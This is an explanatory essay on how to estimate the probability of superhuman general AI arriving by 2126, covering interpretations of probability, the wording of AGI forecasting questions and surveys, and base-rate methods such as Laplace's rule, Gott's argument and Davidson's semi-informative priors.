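# Estimating the probability of superhuman general AI within a century from intuition and analogy

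## What a probability means when an event has no track record

Superhuman general AI is artificial intelligence that outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecasters often give a percentage chance that somebody will build it within the next hundred years. This is an odd use of a percentage, because nobody has built such a system yet and there is no past rate to look up. Its first arrival can happen only once, so waiting will never supply a series of cases. If it doesn't arrive, nobody can score the forecast until the hundred years are up. An insurer pricing the risk of a house fire can count thousands of earlier fires, but a forecaster of superhuman AI has to rely on judgement and indirect evidence.

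### Frequencies and degrees of belief

The most familiar meaning of probability is frequency. If you draw a ball from an urn with 30 white balls and 70 black ones, put it back, and repeat this a few thousand times, about 30% of the draws will be white. On this account, the probability of drawing a white ball is that share.

Defining probability as frequency works poorly for events that happen only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of a coin tossed once, whose frequency of heads is either 0 or 1 even if the coin is fair. Likewise, the probability of superhuman AI within a century would be either 0 or 1, and we would learn which by 2126. Some frequentists appeal instead to the frequency that would result if the trial were repeated forever, but nobody can rerun the century. Richard von Mises, who defined probability through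 infinite sequences, accepted this limit and held that the "probability of death" of one particular person has no meaning.

The main alternative treats a probability as a degree of belief, or credence. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian actuary, developed this view independently in the 1920s and 1930s by tying belief to betting. Your credence in an event is the price, as a fraction of the prize, at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on it. Somebody with a credence of 30% in superhuman AI by 2126 thinks 30 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it arrives and nothing if it doesn't. De Finetti opened a later book with the line "probability does not exist". *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST"* (Costa, 2026) explains that he was denying only that probabilities exist in the world the way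 masses and temperatures do, so the 30% describes the person's belief.

A literal bet can be a poor measure of probability when the outcome changes what the winnings are worth. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended, when he could not have spent the money. A bet on superhuman AI has a milder form of this problem, since money might be worth much more or much less to the winner afterwards. The usual solution is to ask only which price seems fair, whether or not anyone places the bet.

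The betting account works well for detecting probabilities that contradict each other. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to superhuman AI arriving by the end of 2076, 20% to its arriving between 2077 and 2126, and 50% to its arriving by the end of 2126. The first two probabilities add up to 60%, but the forecaster gave 50% for the whole period. A bookmaker can sell the forecaster a $1 ticket on each half, for 40 and 20 cents, and buy a $1 ticket on the whole period from the forecaster for 50 cents. The forecaster is then down 10 cents and can't win it back. If AI arrives in either half, the forecaster collects $1 on one ticket and pays out $1 on another. If it doesn't arrive by the end of 2126, no ticket pays.

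Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and de Finetti called credences "coherent" when nobody can construct one against them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the theorem behind the example. Betting prices that break the laws of probability always allow a sure loss, and, given some limits on which bets count, prices that obey them never do. How much this proves is disputed, because the forecaster could refuse to bet, and reversing every bet would give the forecaster a sure gain. The loss is probably best read as a symptom of inconsistency. As Ramsey saw it, a person with incoherent credences would choose differently depending on how the options were worded, which is a fault even if nobody offers them a bet.

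Coherence is a very weak requirement. A person who gives superhuman AI a probability of 1% and its absence 99% is coherent, and so is someone who swaps the two figures. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit against either of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that de Finetti's rules even let you assign probability 1 to the sentence you are reading ruling the universe. So a forecaster can't defend any estimate by pointing out that the numbers add up. The estimate has to be supported by evidence or by a record of being right.

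### Odds, evidence and scores

Odds are another way of writing a probability: the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A credence of 20% is odds of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, or one to four. They are handy because they turn Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a credence in the light of evidence, into one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

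The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence E is if the claim A is true than if it is false. The odds form of Bayes' rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, P(A given E) = P(A and E) / P(E). Dividing this equation by the same one for "not A" cancels P(E).

If a forecaster thinks superhuman AI has a 20% chance of arriving this century, their odds are 0.25. Evidence that is three times as probable if it is coming as if it isn't raises those odds to 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 / 1.75, or about 43%. A forecaster who starts at 1% and accepts the same ratio moves only to about 3%. Bayes' rule determines how to update a probability, but it doesn't provide the starting probability or the likelihood ratio. One can calculate the ratio for dice, but for evidence such as a new AI system passing a hard exam, forecasters have to use their judgement.

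Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher, reproduces an example in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*. The blogger Scott Alexander made 37 predictions for 2019 at 80%, and 31 of them came true, or 84%, which is close to the stated probability. But a well-calibrated forecast can still be unhelpful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, somebody who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

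Scoring rules measure both things at once. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Because the gap is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, and 0.25 by exaggerating to 90%. The logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, also rewards honesty but is harsher on false certainty, with an infinite penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens.

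Scoring forecasts against outcomes works well for elections and rain, but someone who estimates in 2026 the probability of superhuman AI within a century may die before the outcome is known.

### Alexander's defence of the number

In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), Alexander defends putting probabilities on one-off events, largely because they help people communicate clearly. Everyone accepts sentences like "people probably won't land on Mars before 2050". But "very unlikely" describes both a landing on Pluto by 2050 and a trip to the Andromeda galaxy, even though the second is much less likely. One could add phrases such as "extraordinarily unlikely, bordering on impossible" and explain how they rank, but a percentage scale already has a hundred ranked steps. "Unlikely" also covers both 5% and 25%, and a space agency might well act differently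 on those two estimates.

The statistician David Spiegelhalter recalls in *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* (Scientific American, 2024) that American military chiefs gave the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a 30% chance of success. In the report that reached President Kennedy, this became "a fair chance". The invasion went ahead and failed.

Alexander also argues that such numbers are useful for making decisions. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record, might put the chance of a president's impeachment at 17%. An oil trader who relies on their estimates will do better over the years than one who picks figures at random or always adds five points to theirs. If somebody objects that 17% is not a real probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way.

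The third argument answers people who hear any percentage as a claim to expertise. Alexander compares a coin known to be fair, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unidentified process whose outcomes somebody has sorted into "heads" and "tails" without telling you how. The probability of heads is 50% in each case, though you know a great deal about the first and almost nothing about the last. For Alexander, the number expresses how likely each outcome is, not how much the speaker knows. Ordinary words leave this out too. A philosopher of religion after a lifetime's study and a teenager after two seconds' thought can both say "I'm not sure" about God, and you would have to ask how much thought went into each answer.

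The argument from communication seems right, and it applies equally to AI. The argument from usefulness applies less well, because the oil trader's gain depends on Samotsvety's record on questions whose answers are now known. Alexander grants that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about Mars or impeachment, but he still thinks a number is the best way to state a lightly held opinion.

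### The objection that such numbers only look like knowledge

The sharpest opposition comes from critical rationalists, followers of the philosopher Karl Popper, who hold that knowledge grows when people make guesses and then criticise them. Masrani, writing before Alexander's essay, criticises an estimate for almost exactly this event. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord drew on the overall view of the expert community, which he took to be "something like a one in two chance" that AI able to outperform humans at almost every task will arrive in the coming century. Masrani imagines another expert who has also surveyed the literature and announces 0.00001%. Neither has given the other anything to correct. Masrani says such a figure measures only the speaker's feeling of confidence unless data or simulation constrains it.

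On this view, good calibration does not justify such a probability. Alexander's 31 out of 37 is evidence about Alexander, and a few hundred questions from a pub quiz book could have provided the same evidence without any reference to the future. Masrani adds a point that applies especially to AI. Whether anyone builds superhuman AI depends on what people discover first, and nobody can know today what those discoveries will be. Some other events, like the return of Halley's comet, will presumably happen whatever we learn in the meantime.

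Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* brings a similar charge against "P(doom)", the slang for someone's probability that AI will wipe out humanity. If a person says 30%, either outcome is consistent with it, so nothing could show that the person was wrong. As for the shmrobability, the essay replies that a rough heuristic has no business in a calculation of expected value, and that a serious input has to meet serious standards. (The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor press a version of this complaint against the use of such numbers in policy.)

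An outcome can't refute a forecast of 30%, but it does count for or against it. If superhuman AI arrives, the person who said 90% gave that outcome three times the probability that the person who said 30% did. By Bayes' rule, this is a likelihood ratio of three in favour of whatever view of the world lay behind the 90%. That evidence is weak and may come very late. The point about future discoveries is also weaker than it seems, because although we can't know what researchers will find, we can know something about how hard they are looking and how similar searches have gone. The forecast will change as discoveries come in, but every forecast changes with new information.

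Masrani's example of an exchange of bare numbers is harder to dismiss, because answering "one in two" with "0.00001%" really does teach nobody anything. Alexander partly agrees, describing a probability as the result of a process of reasoning and an expert's quoted figure as only a pointer to arguments that one must then read. The obvious remedy is to show the reasoning, which makes the number no more certain but means it is no longer a bare assertion. If a forecaster states which past cases supplied the starting number, which evidence changed it and by what likelihood ratio, a critic can attack a particular step, which is the kind of criticism Masrani wants people to exchange.

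### Does knowing nothing mean 50%?

Alexander mistakenly claims that someone with zero knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should start with a probability of 50%. This relies on an old idea, which John Maynard Keynes named the principle of indifference, that possibilities should get equal probabilities if you have no reason to favour one over another.

If a forecaster gives every listed outcome equal probability, the estimate depends on how the outcomes are listed, even when the evidence stays the same. With two outcomes, superhuman AI arriving by 2126 or not, the probability of arrival by 2126 is 50%. If the list instead has arrival by 2076, arrival between 2077 and 2126, and no arrival by then, the probability rises to about 67%. If it has arrival by 2126, arrival in the following hundred years, arrival later still, and no arrival ever, the probability falls to 25%.

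Listing the alternatives more carefully doesn't solve this problem, as a standard puzzle shows. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If every length is equally likely, the probability that a cube has a side of half a foot or less is one half. Those same cubes have faces of a quarter of a square foot or less, so if every area is equally likely, the probability is a quarter. If every volume is equally likely, it is an eighth. The philosopher Terrence Fine, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drew the general lesson that someone truly ignorant about a set of alternatives is just as ignorant about the ways of combining or subdividing them. The online essay *On Having No Clue* observes that it is circular to defend a particular division as the reasonable one because its parts are equally probable.

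The principle does work in some cases. If there is a prize behind one of three doors, one in three is surely right, because nothing you know distinguishes the doors. The same goes for Alexander's mystery process. Somebody assigned the labels "heads" and "tails" arbitrarily and hid the assignment, so you could swap them and your information would be the same. Knowing about that symmetry is what justifies 50%. You can't swap "superhuman AI arrives" and "superhuman AI does not arrive" in the same way. Chugg and Masrani (2024), in *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, an episode of their podcast, object to letting 50% mean both "equally likely" and "no idea", and for a question like this one they have a point. Some philosophers would respond to total ignorance with a range of probabilities, perhaps from 0 to 1, or with no probability at all.

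This does little damage to Alexander's practical advice, because Alexander immediately adds that nobody is in that state of ignorance. People balk at 50% because they know things, for instance that most technologies have not destroyed the world. A starting probability for superhuman AI also has to come from what people know, including which earlier predicted inventions arrived and which didn't, and the considerable evidence about AI itself.

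Take, then, a forecaster who sits down in December 2026 to find a probability for the period to the end of 2126. The work has these steps:

1. Word the question so that it will have a clear answer.
2. Get a starting number from comparable past cases.
3. Adjust it for analogies with brains, flight and other technologies.
4. Update it on the progress of AI.
5. Test the result against intuition.
6. Compare it with other people's forecasts.
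7. Report it, along with how firmly one holds it.
8. Decide what it can be used for.

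## Wording the question so that it has an answer

As Toby Ord has warned, the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) covers several different things, so a forecaster has to settle what counts as AGI before giving a probability. Suppose that in 2060 a company unveils an AI that beats the best human lawyers, engineers and novelists at everything they do on a screen, but costs eight times as much as they do and can't wire a house. Two people who had bet on whether AGI would exist by then could argue for years about who won.

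### What needs settling

"Human-level" could refer to an average worker, a good professional or the best person alive. The range of tasks matters too. "Every task" is a much stricter condition than "virtually every task", since a single exception can keep it from being met indefinitely.

Whether to include physical work is a separate choice, because robots may lag behind software by years. Some definitions also set a price limit, because hardly anybody would hire an AI that does an accountant's job for $5,000 an hour, even though it has the ability.

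Whether superhuman AI could be built is a different question from whether it will be built. People could have returned to the surface of the Moon at any time after 1972, but for half a century nobody did. Similarly, a ban on superhuman AI would stop companies from building it without making it any less feasible. It is much easier, though, to check whether a machine exists than whether somebody could have made one.

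The question needs a fixed end date, because "within a century" moves forward by a year every year. A forecast for "before 2100" leaves out the last 27 years of a century that ends in 2126. Somebody also has to judge whether the AI has arrived, and the forecaster has to decide what happens to the question if governments ban the technology or a war destroys the laboratories.

### Definitions in use

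Forecasters have made these choices in very different ways. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked about AI that matches people at mental work for the same cost. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the two definitions that the research project AI Impacts uses in its surveys of AI researchers, one covering all tasks and the other all occupations. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, experts and superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments) estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

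The organisers of that tournament also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives LEAP's definition of AGI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, prefers the term "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

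| Forecast | What the AI must do | Physical work | Built, or only possible? | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Match any human at virtually any cognitive task, for no more money | Left out | Built | Nobody named |
| Grace and colleagues, all tasks | Beat human workers at every task, more cheaply | Included | Possible | Nobody named |
| Grace and colleagues, all occupations | Beat human workers in every occupation, more cheaply | Included | Possible | Nobody named |
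| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Satisfy Nick Bostrom that AGI exists | Up to Bostrom | Built | Bostrom |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP | Beat 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Left out | Built and on sale | A majority of the panel |
| Lifland and colleagues, TED-AI | Beat top human experts at virtually all tasks, so that it can automate all white-collar work | Left out | Built | Nobody named |

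The imaginary AI of 2060 is too expensive to meet Davidson's definition, either of the AI Impacts definitions, or LEAP's, though it would meet LEAP's if the company halved the price. It also fails both AI Impacts definitions on the wiring. It probably counts as TED-AI already. Nobody would know whether it counts under the tournament's question until Bostrom gave his opinion.

LEAP's definition is also easier to meet than it looks. An AI that outperforms nine lawyers in ten but not the best one can meet it, and the tenth of the tasks it is allowed to fail might be the hardest tenth. A footnote to the same announcement sets a higher standard, top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so even careful forecasters can end up using two definitions in one document. TED-AI is the closest of these to superhuman general AI. But Lifland and colleagues spend most of their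 update on a narrower milestone, AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human AI researchers. Their date for that milestone is too early to use as a date for superhuman general AI.

### Forecasts with an "if" in them

Some of these forecasts are conditional. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. AI Impacts tells people who answer its question about all tasks to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". An unconditional forecast has to include the disruptions, and the two are related like this:

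P(AI arrives) = P(no disruption) × P(AI arrives if there is none) + P(disruption) × P(AI arrives anyway)

Suppose someone gives superhuman AI an 80% chance of arriving if no ban or catastrophe prevents it. If they also think there is a 15% chance of a ban or catastrophe, and a 20% chance of the AI arriving even then, their unconditional probability is 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.71, or 71%. The conditional probability is better for arguing about the technology, but a pension fund or a government needs the unconditional one because it will have to deal with whichever outcome occurs.

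A forecast date can also depend on an unstated condition. The median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, a median year of 2050. These experts therefore give AGI roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), but a headline that gave only the year would suggest 50%.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, using nearly the same questions each time. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted for the 2016 survey replied, or 21%. In October 2023 the team wrote to everyone it could contact who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022, around 20,000 people. It got 2,778 replies and puts the response rate at 15%.

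The 2023 questionnaire covered 39 particular tasks, four occupations, when AI could do everything, and the effects on society, including the risk of human extinction. The team assigned most questions to random subsets of the respondents, so nobody saw all of them; 1,714 people answered the question about all tasks and 774 answered the one about all occupations. For 33 of the 39 tasks, the combined forecast gave AI at least an even chance of being able to do the task within ten years. One exception was installing the electrical wiring in a new home, where the forecast reached an even chance at 17 years, according to an earlier version of the paper by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024).

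To get one forecast from so many people, the team asks each person for three points, each a year and a probability. It fits a smooth curve that rises from 0% towards 100% to each person's points, then averages the curves. The headline date is the year when the average curve crosses 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

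| Survey | Replies | Even chance of AI doing all tasks | Even chance of AI doing all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date for all tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The combined 2023 forecast gave a 10% chance that AI would do all tasks by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would do all occupations by 2037.

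AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. By then, some of the answers were out of date. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054, whereas by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of important open problems.

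### All tasks against all occupations

The two right-hand columns of dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every job. Yet the dates are 75 years apart in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. The LessWrong post *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* asks whether researchers really expect generations to pass between AI doing everything better than people and AI being able to take over the last jobs.

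Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but one difference is that only the question about tasks tells respondents to assume that science continues undisturbed. If the forecast for all tasks reaches 80% by 2116 on this assumption, and disruption alone lowers the forecast for all occupations to 50%, respondents must see at least a three-in-eight chance of a disaster or ban that stops AI from reaching that level by then. That is a pessimistic view, though some of them may hold it.

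The question about occupations also comes at the end of a series. Respondents first say when AI will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they think will be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may bring to mind obstacles that the words "every task" do not. In the earlier version of the paper, Grace and colleagues add that people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may estimate when employers will adopt AI, even though the instructions tell them to consider only feasibility.

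These explanations could all be partly right, but none of them justifies quoting 2047 alone, as most people do. Grace acknowledged this after the previous round in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), which warns that its headline date "biasedly" leaves out the answers about occupations. Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data combines the two sets of answers, which seems fairer, though an average of two conflicting answers isn't necessarily closer to the truth than either.

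### Asking for a probability or asking for a year

AI Impacts also asked the question in two forms. It asked half of the respondents how many years it would take before there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI had reached the milestone. It asked the other half how likely AI was to reach the milestone within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50.

Both forms ask for points on the same curve, and people were assigned to them at random, so the results should be about equal. In 2023, the people who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of AI doing all tasks 17 years away. For the people who were given years and asked for probabilities, the combined curve reached 50% only after 34 years. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% in 17 years should give more than 50% for 20 years, but the second group's curve was still below 50% at that point.

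Asking about fixed years also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues have no evidence about which form of the question is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. Their published date of 2047 therefore combines the answers of the group asked about fixed years, which pointed to about 2057, with those of the other group, which pointed to about 2040.

### What the gaps say about the intuitions

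Most of us make up a probability for superhuman AI only when somebody asks, using whatever the question brings to mind. That would explain why changes in wording that shouldn't matter can shift the answer by decades.

Some survey results hint that changes to the question that should matter sometimes don't. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on a survey from late 2019 that asked about machines able to do "every or almost every task" that people can do. Its respondents gave an even chance by 2060. That target is easier than literally every task, so its date should have been earlier, but AI Impacts got 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022 for literally every task. The comparison is rough, since different people answered in different years. Similarly, respondents in 2023 gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem in 27 years, but of doing every task better than people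 in 24. That three-year difference could be an accident of who answered which question. The gap between tasks and occupations is much larger, and it has appeared in every survey for which AI Impacts has compared the two.

A wording effect shifts a whole group's answers in the same direction, so a bigger sample makes the average more precise but doesn't remove the bias. The usual defence of such surveys, that a crowd's average can be accurate even when its members are not, depends on people's mistakes pointing in different directions and cancelling out.

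For a forecast that runs to 2126, asking about all occupations gives "about even", while asking about all tasks gives "probably". The average curve for all occupations crosses 50% in 2116, which leaves only ten years for it to rise further, while the curve for all tasks crosses 50% almost eighty years before the forecast ends.

The surveys are better evidence of how researchers' estimates have changed than of what those estimates are. AI Impacts asked the same questions in 2022 and 2023, and respondents predicted much earlier dates in 2023 for both tasks and occupations. Of the two forms of the question about tasks, even the one that drew later dates gave 34 years in 2023, compared with 37 for both forms combined in 2022. Any bias from the wording was presumably present in both years, so AI researchers very probably did change their minds.

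### The people who didn't reply

The other common complaint is that 85% of the researchers invited never answered. If half of the respondents hold some view, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%, depending on what the others think. A more realistic worry is that people who find advanced AI exciting or frightening may be more likely to respond.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says that a 15% response rate is normal or better for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but predicted only about 10% for mailings to more than 20,000 people. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, so few people can have quit partway through because the questions put them off. People who had thought a little or very little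 about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of human extinction or something similarly bad as the whole sample, 5%.

This last check is good, but it concerns the risk of extinction, not the date AI arrives. The best evidence on dates is about where people studied. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate, and they expected AI to do all tasks 11 years earlier than the others did. Even if half of everyone invited had studied in Asia, correcting for this would bring the combined date forward by only about a year. There may be larger biases that nobody has measured, but the known effects of non-response are far smaller than the effects of wording, and a forecaster can choose the wording.

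### A model question

The forecaster of December 2026 could use this one:

> By the end of 2126, will anyone have built an AI system that outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks?

The following rules go with it:

- "The best humans" are the top performers in each kind of work, at their 2026 standard and without help from AI. Without a fixed year, the bar would rise as people got better with AI tools.
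- "Virtually all" means at least 95% of a large sample of tasks from every kind of mental work, including research, management and the arts. The figure is arbitrary, but it stops people from arguing over the last few exceptions.
- Physical work doesn't count, although the thinking behind it does. Planning an operation is on the list and holding the scalpel isn't.
- There is no cost limit, but somebody must have actually run the system on tasks like these. A design that would probably work is not enough.
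- Several programs working together count as one system if a user can hand them any of the tasks.
- A panel of nine people, whom the national academies of science choose in 2126, decides by majority. A named individual won't do, since Bostrom would be 153.
- If a ban, a war, a pandemic or a simple loss of interest keeps anyone from building the system in time, the answer is "no".

The rule about bans and catastrophes makes the question unconditional. The forecaster can start by assuming that research continues undisturbed, but then has to lower the probability to allow for the chance that it doesn't. If governments ban superhuman AI in 2090 after somebody has already built it, the answer is still "yes". It is also "yes" if the AI itself causes a catastrophe that leaves no panel to judge the question.

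## Getting a starting number from comparable cases

Once the question is worded, the forecaster needs a starting probability. It has to come from how often and how quickly people have succeeded at other things they tried to do.

### The outside view

Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo distinguished two ways of predicting how a project will go. Someone who takes the inside view thinks through the project's steps, its likely obstacles and the time each will take. Someone who takes the outside view starts by asking how similar projects went. Suppose a couple list every job in their kitchen renovation, from removing the cupboards to tiling the wall, and expect it to take six weeks. If the last ten kitchens on their street took fifteen weeks on average, fifteen is the better first guess, because that average includes delays nobody had planned for, such as burst pipes and late deliveries.

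To use the outside view, you choose a comparison class, which is a set of past cases similar to yours. You then find its base rate, which is how often (or how fast) the thing happened in those cases, and adjust for whatever is unusual about your case. If the couple's kitchen is twice the size of the others, they should expect more than fifteen weeks.

Every case belongs to many classes, which can give different starting numbers. A 60-year-old marathon runner who smokes is a 60-year-old, a marathon runner and a smoker, and these groups die at different rates. An insurer can look for other 60-year-old marathon runners who smoke. A forecaster of superhuman AI can't narrow the class like that, because no machine yet outperforms the best humans at virtually everything. The forecaster has to use a looser class, and several are defensible. One is the class of ambitious scientific goals, where scientists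 succeeded in finding drugs that cure infections but alchemists failed to turn lead into gold.

AI researchers have not built superhuman general AI in the 70 years since a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field in 1956. This evidence doesn't depend on the choice of class, and a forecaster might reasonably ask how far it should lower the probability.

### Laplace's rule of succession

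The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked on a similar problem. He asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow if you know only that it has risen every day so far. Using the share of past days with a sunrise as the probability would give 100% even after three days, which is too few to justify certainty. The same method would give superhuman general AI a probability of 0% every year until it arrived.

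Laplace assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* derives the result by imagining billiard balls rolled along a table. The first ball stops at a random point, and its distance from the left-hand edge represents the unknown chance. Each later ball counts as a success if it stops to the left of the first and a failure if it stops to the right.

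Suppose that m balls have all been failures, so the first ball is the leftmost of m + 1. Together they divide the table into m + 2 gaps, counting the two ends. All left-to-right orders are equally likely, so the next ball is equally likely to end up in any of the gaps, and only one of them is to the left of the first ball. Therefore:

chance that the next trial succeeds after m failures = 1 / (m + 2)

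If each year of AI research is a trial, 70 failures give a chance of 1/72, or about 1.4%, for 2027.

The same picture works for longer periods. The first ball has a 1/(m + 1) chance of being the leftmost of m + 1 balls, and a 1/(m + n + 1) chance of being the leftmost after n more. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that m failures will be followed by n more, which is (m + 1)/(m + n + 1). The chance of at least one success in the next n trials is what remains:

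n / (m + n + 1)

For the hundred years to the end of 2126, this is 100/171, or 58%.

That figure is hard to believe because the same rule, applied in 1956 before any failures, gives AI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance (10/11) of arriving within ten. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, objects that anyone could have known beforehand that very ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Seventy years of failure have lowered the probability, but it started so high that it is still too high.

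The rule's result also depends on how long a trial is. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without seeing an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gives the next decade a 67% chance of being quiet. The other treats each year as a trial and gets 52%. They have the same evidence, but before seeing it, the first had unknowingly assumed a 50% chance of an earthquake in any decade, and the second 91%. For AI, trial length matters less than it used to, because so many years have passed. Trials of a decade give a 56% chance of superhuman general AI within the next century, and trials of a month give 59%.

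### Gott's argument from elapsed time

Richard Gott, a Princeton astrophysicist, reached almost the same number by a different argument. When he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, he reasoned that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so it was equally likely to have come at any point in the Wall's lifetime. The Wall therefore had an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already had.

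To apply this method to AI, we consider the period of trying to build superhuman general AI without success, which has lasted 70 years so far. If that period ends within the next 100 years, it will have lasted at most 170 years, and today will fall in the last 100/170 of it. If we assume today is equally likely to fall at any point in the period, the probability of this is 100/170, or about 59%.

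Laplace's formula gives 100/171, and the extra 1 in the denominator comes from dividing time into whole years. With months it becomes 1,200/2,041, and as the trials get shorter the result approaches 100/170. Sevilla and Erdil recommend this limit as a replacement for Laplace's rule when there are no natural trials. The two methods agree because both use only the elapsed time.

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, accepts that you are equally likely to be at any point in something's life if you don't know its age. Once you know its age, how much longer you should expect it to last depends on how long such things usually last, and Gott's argument can't supply that. Davidson gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. Nobody would expect it to come down in about another month, because most buildings last for decades.

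Gott's rule can also give too low a probability. In 1996 Gott applied it to the Chicago White Sox, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1917. By Caves's calculation, the rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. If each of the 30 major-league clubs had been equally likely to win each year, the chance would have been 26%. The 26% was clearly the better estimate beforehand because it used a comparison class. The White Sox did win in 2005, but that proves little by itself. Caves concludes that Gott's rule suits only things with no identifiable time scale. Research projects don't have a very definite time scale, but we know that big ones usually take longer than a year.

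### Davidson's correction

Davidson keeps Laplace's way of learning from failure but changes the starting probability. Laplace's rule works as if we had seen one success and one failure before the first real trial, which Davidson calls "virtual" observations. Keeping the one virtual success but raising the number of virtual failures to 299 lowers the chance of success on the first trial from 1 in 2 to 1 in 300.

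In general, a first-trial probability of p with one virtual success means 1/p − 1 virtual failures. After m real failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(1/p + m). With p = 1/300 and 70 failures, that is 1/370 for 2027, so the chance of failing that year is 369/370. If 2027 fails, the chance of failing in 2028 is 370/371, and so on. The chance of a hundred more failures is:

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 468/469

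Everything cancels except 369/469. The chance of a success by the end of 2126 is therefore 100/469, or 21%. The same cancelling works for any p, m and n, so:

chance of success in the next n years = n / (1/p − 1 + m + n)

Setting p to 1/2 gives Laplace's formula again. The effect of the other choices looks like this:

| First-trial probability | Chance in the first 100 years, as seen from 1956 | Chance in the 100 years to the end of 2126, after 70 failures |
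|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | Just over 9% | Just under 9% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 21% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 37% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 58% |

Seventy years of failure greatly lower Laplace's forecast but barely change one that started at 1/1000, because someone who started there would not have expected success by now. Davidson concludes that the long failure to build AGI is a reason to distrust very confident forecasts of its early arrival, but only a weak reason to think it nearly impossible. Anyone who gives AGI a very low probability on this kind of evidence must have thought it extremely hard from the start.

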